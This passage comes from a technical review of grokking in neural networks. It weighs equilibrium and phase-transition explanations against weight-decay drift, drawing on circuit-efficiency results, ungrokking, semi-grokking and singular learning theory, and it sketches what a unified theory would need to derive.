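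Some of the networks may also not have reached equilibrium. At a training fraction of 0.4, 40,000 steps are about 18,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. Grokking can be very slow near the critical fraction, so some networks counted as disordered might have generalized with more training. Longer runs would show whether the critical fraction stays the same or keeps falling.

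Since every network started from random weights, the experiment could not detect hysteresis. A direct test would train two sets of networks at the same fraction near the transition, one starting from random weights and the other from weights that already generalize. If both states persist in large networks after very long training, the transition is probably first-order. If the two sets end up in the same state at every fraction, there is no evidence of a barrier between the two states.

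## Whether both accounts can describe one process

The two accounts could both be right if equilibrium determines whether a network ends up generalizing and drift determines when it does so. The falling norm could also carry the network through a phase transition, or different cases of grokking could have different causes. All three explanations must account for an apparent contradiction about what weight decay does.

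### What the norm penalty favours

In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the norm penalty works against the specialized state, because it is lowest when a neuron's weights are zero. Suppose we multiply the ordinary decay term in their model of modular addition by a factor a. The action for one frequency, divided by p, becomes

aΦ − gΦ² + (c/3)Φ³

and its two minima are equally deep when g² = 4ac/3. Making this term four times as strong therefore doubles the value of g at which waves appear. On the drift account, by contrast, the norm penalty is what moves the network towards the general solution.

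Both statements can be correct, because the accounts compare the general solution with different alternatives. Rubin and colleagues compare it with neurons that have learned nothing about the rule. The drift account compares it with a network that has memorized its training data using large weights, and Rubin and colleagues' calculations include no such network. They do not state this explanation themselves; it is an inference from their equations.

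A made-up example shows how the two effects fit together. Suppose a network that has learned nothing has V = 0 and a training loss of 1. The general solution has V = 4, the memorizing solution has V = 12, and both have zero training loss. The table gives the regularized loss, which is the training loss plus (λ/2) · V.

| λ | Nothing learned | General solution | Memorizing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
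| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The general solution has a lower regularized loss than the memorizing one at every positive λ, but above λ = 0.5, learning nothing gives an even lower loss. Stronger decay therefore improves the general solution's loss relative to memorization but worsens it relative to learning nothing.

### The critical amount of data

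In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) separate the question of whether a network generalizes from the question of when it does. They describe the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which is the one that needs a smaller weight norm to produce scores of a given size.

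On this account, a network groks if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, in which they trained only the strength of each table. The test loss never fell when the generalizing table needed the larger norm, and it fell together with the training loss when the two tables learned equally fast.

A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a generalizing circuit already gives the right answer. Their relative efficiency therefore depends on the amount of data, and the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They made some networks memorize by giving the training examples random answers, and others generalize by training them on large parts of the addition table. For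 output scores of a given size, the weight norm of the memorizing networks grew with the dataset, while that of the generalizing networks did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy on the removed examples fell almost to zero, although the networks still answered the remaining training examples correctly. They call this "ungrokking". The drift account can explain it too, because the memorizing solution has the lower norm when so few examples remain.

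The critical dataset size should not depend on λ, because changing λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Experiments largely confirm this. When Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment on modular addition with different decay strengths, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided, as they did for most of their other tasks. In this comparison, the amount of data is therefore the control parameter, and λ mainly affects the speed.

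The result applies only when decay is weak enough for both circuits to fit the training data. Very strong decay can prevent grokking for a different reason, because it favours learning little or nothing over either circuit. The runs at λ = 5, which never memorized, are consistent with this. A strong enough penalty also removes the learned state in Ersoy and Wiesner's deep linear networks. A complete diagram of the final states therefore needs both λ and the amount of data as axes. Bi and colleagues drew such a diagram for p = 113, though some of the networks on it might have generalized with more training.

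Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, also separate which solution is favoured from when training reaches it, but they use volume instead of norm. Around a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the local learning coefficient. With n training examples, the free energy of the region is approximately

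n · (training loss) + ℓ · log n

If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller ℓ is therefore favoured, increasingly as n grows. The preferred solution can switch abruptly at a critical n, which would be a first-order transition. Cullen and colleagues stress that n is the amount of data, not training time. In their experiments, estimates of ℓ tracked the onset of generalization, but the theory does not predict when generalization begins.

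### When the amount of data also sets the delay

The division into whether and when breaks down near the critical dataset size, where the same difference in efficiency affects both. Varma and colleagues do not derive a delay, but a simplified version of their model gives one. Suppose both circuits have two layers, produce the same outputs on the training set and train by gradient flow with small λ. Let R be the squared norm that the memorizing circuit needs for a given output, divided by the squared norm that the generalizing circuit needs. The time for the generalizing circuit to grow from 1% to 50% of the output is then

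(4.6/(R − 1) + 0.7) / (2λ)

The delay is 1.1/λ if the memorizing circuit needs four times the squared norm of the generalizing circuit, and 230/λ if it needs only 1% more. The generalizing circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one in both cases, and both delays are proportional to 1/λ, but the second is about 200 times longer. A larger training set raises R and shortens the delay, which is consistent with the strong effect of data on grokking times. The total V hardly changes for most of the delay, because the generalizing circuit is still too small to replace much of the memorizing one.

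More data also speeds up grokking in Kozyrev's model, because it lowers the entropy of the initial state and therefore the free-energy barrier. Kozyrev compares this to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering its barrier.

Varma and colleagues observed extreme delays in generalization near the critical size. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, or about 12–16% of the table. At least six of the 200 networks clearly settled at a middling test accuracy, which they call "semi-grokking". Others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

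In one highlighted run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy reached about 55% after eight million epochs and stayed there for another ten million, until the norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The standard settings were η = 0.001 and λ = 1 with full-batch training, so each epoch was one step. With the constants that Truong and colleagues calibrated on a similar transformer, the delay law gives a delay of about 3,000 steps for these settings.

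The two-circuit formula doesn't easily explain this run either. A wait of ten million steps would require the two squared norms to agree to within about 0.02%, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was slowly strengthening a more efficient generalizing circuit. A barrier between the two solutions could also explain the wait.

This run also suggests that the critical training fraction of about 0.4 that Bi and colleagues found might fall with longer training, since a network trained on only 12% of the table eventually generalized. The two groups used different transformers, so the comparison is only rough.

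### Signs of two stable states

The starting point also seems to matter near the critical size, as it would at a first-order transition. One randomly initialized network reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 training examples, while networks that started from a general solution ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. In one set of experiments, networks that started from a general solution always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights.

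This resembles hysteresis, but the randomly initialized networks may have needed more time. They may also have found less efficient generalizing circuits, since efficiency varied considerably between seeds. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. In the ungrokking runs, final test accuracy changed smoothly with dataset size, which looks more like a mixture of circuits than a jump between two states.

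The theory of Varma and colleagues allows either a mixture of circuits or a single circuit, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. If the output is homogeneous of degree L, an output of strength s needs a squared weight norm proportional to s^(2/L). They prove that if the circuits give identical scores on the training set, a mixture has the lowest regularized loss when L is below 2. When L is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit should produce the entire output.

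When L is above 2, there is also a barrier, because splitting the output between two circuits can require a larger total norm than using either alone. For L = 3, the barrier is about 26% of the norm penalty if the circuits are equally efficient. If the memorizing circuit needs four times the squared norm of the other, the barrier is only about 0.5% of the memorizing circuit's penalty. These figures assume that the total output on the training set stays fixed.

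Both accounts could therefore apply to the same task at different dataset sizes. Well above the critical size, the barrier might be too low to matter, and drift would determine the delay. Near the critical size, the barrier would be higher and the norm difference that drives the exchange would be smaller, so a network could remain trapped for a very long time. Batch noise cannot have freed the network in the long training run described above, but instabilities in AdamW might have. Varma and colleagues report unexplained fluctuations in training loss and spikes in test accuracy in another semi-grokking run. However, the barrier calculation treats each circuit as a fixed mechanism with adjustable strength, whereas a real network has to learn its circuits.

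### The falling norm as a control parameter

A slowly falling weight norm might act as a control parameter even though it changes during training, much as temperature does when a liquid cools slowly. This would require the direction of the weights to settle at each norm before the norm changes much. At some critical norm, the memorizing state would become unstable, and the network would move suddenly to the generalizing solution without needing noise. The delay before generalization would be the time the norm takes to fall to that critical value.

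The nearly constant norm at grokking across a tenfold range of learning rates is weaker evidence for this idea than it appears. The learning rate η multiplies both the gradient update and the weight decay, so if steps are small and there is no noise, changing η changes how many steps a network takes along its path, but not the path itself. The network therefore groks at the same norm whatever the mechanism.

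Changing λ is more informative because it changes how fast the weights shrink relative to the gradient's effect. In the experiments of Truong and colleagues, networks trained with a higher λ grokked at a lower norm. A delay between reaching the critical norm and generalizing could explain this, since faster shrinkage would carry the norm further below the critical value during the delay. But the critical norm would then have to be at least as high as the norm at which networks grokked under the weakest decay, and networks held well above that norm also grokked.

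The critical norm could be still higher, in which case the delay should grow without limit as the held norm approaches it. The clamp experiment shows no sign of this in the range tested, since the curve flattens at the highest norms.

A more serious problem is that the direction of the weights settles too slowly. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone would take about 300 steps to lower the norm from 1.15 to 0.85 times its usual value at grokking. Networks held at norms in this range took between 1,500 and 13,000 steps to grok. A norm falling at that rate would pass through the whole range before the network could reorganize. In free training, the norm must therefore be nearly constant by the time the network generalizes, which is consistent with the idea that λ determines the norm at which the network stays until it generalizes.

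The idea of a swept norm may still apply to networks that start with very large weights, as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, because the direction of the weights has to change substantially only near the end. But the theorem describes a change in the kind of solution the network finds, not a barrier that disappears at a particular norm.

A grokking rate that depends on the norm would fit the clamp results better than a critical norm. Let r(w) be 1/T_grok for a network held at norm w. If progress depended only on the current norm, a freely trained network would grok when the sum of r(w) over its training steps reached 1. Researchers could test this by computing the sum from the clamp measurements and the norm curve of a free run. If the prediction failed, the norm alone would not be enough to describe the network's progress.

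### Several mechanisms under one name

Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena. Some cases clearly differ, since the delay in the linear estimators of Levi and colleagues can come from the accuracy threshold, while networks that learn modular addition build new internal representations. Neither drift under weight decay nor the barriers that an L2 penalty creates can explain grokking in runs without weight decay.

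Other theories fit neither account. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two models of rule learning and finds exact critical exponents, which describe power-law behaviour near a transition and usually belong to continuous transitions. The paper attributes grokking to the locality of the rule the network has to learn, and compares its predictions with networks that learn cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells.

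DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, argue that complexity matters more than the weight norm. They simplified a network's weights as far as possible without changing its loss by more than a fixed amount, and measured the size of the compressed file. This size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Networks without regularization remained complex and did not generalize in these experiments. A small norm doesn't guarantee low complexity, because small weights can still store a lot of information in their exact values.

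Truong and colleagues take the opposite view in their March paper and present grokking as one case of a general norm-driven process. This is too broad, because lowering the ℓ2 norm does not lead to the right answer in the sparse recovery problem. But allowing for several mechanisms does not settle the dispute over modular addition with weight decay, which both accounts are meant to explain. It could also let researchers excuse any failed prediction unless they can say in advance which mechanism applies.

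To connect runs with and without weight decay, Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. In a simple version, the delay would be proportional to 1/(λ + λ₀), where λ₀ represents gradient descent's own effect. The delay would then level off smoothly as λ approaches zero. If a different mechanism, such as the instabilities in Adam, takes over instead, its signs should appear only when λ is small.

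Under Ersoy and Wiesner's account, deeper networks should have longer delays, and learning should proceed in stages, up to one for each feature of the data. The plateaus in Varma and colleagues' runs look like such stages, but a series of increasingly efficient circuits could also produce them. Varying depth and batch size in those runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What a single theory would have to derive

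A single theory would have to treat the norm and the direction of the weights together. Write the weights as θ = w · u, where w is the norm and u is a vector of length 1. With training loss F, gradient flow with weight decay gives

dw/dt = −u · ∇F − λw

du/dt = −[∇F − (u · ∇F)u] / w

The decay coefficient appears only in the first equation. Weight decay therefore changes the direction of the weights only indirectly, by changing the norm at which the gradient acts.

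For the equilibrium part, the theory needs the free energy as a function of w and an order parameter m that depends on direction. For modular addition, m could be the share of the network's scores that comes from the generalizing circuit. With noise of strength T and N weights, the free energy is

G(w, m) = G₀(w, m) + λw²/2 − (N − 1)T log w

Here G₀ measures both how well the directions with a given m fit the training data at norm w and how many such directions there are. The last term reflects the larger number of weight settings available at a larger norm. G₀ is hard to calculate for a finite training set, where the network can memorize the training examples and still fail on the rest. The calculation would show whether a barrier separates memorization from generalization at each norm, and how the barrier's height depends on the amount of data.

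The theory would then have to describe motion on this surface at the finite λ used in experiments. The existing theorems on drift assume that λ approaches zero, while the equilibrium theory assumes unlimited training time. A successful theory should predict, for example, how much longer a network takes to grok when its norm stays high. Truong and colleagues measured this delay but did not derive it.

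AdamW rescales the gradient but not the weight decay, so its equilibrium generally does not follow from the free energy above. A theory of the standard grokking experiments, which use AdamW, would have to derive the long-run distribution of the weights from the update rule.
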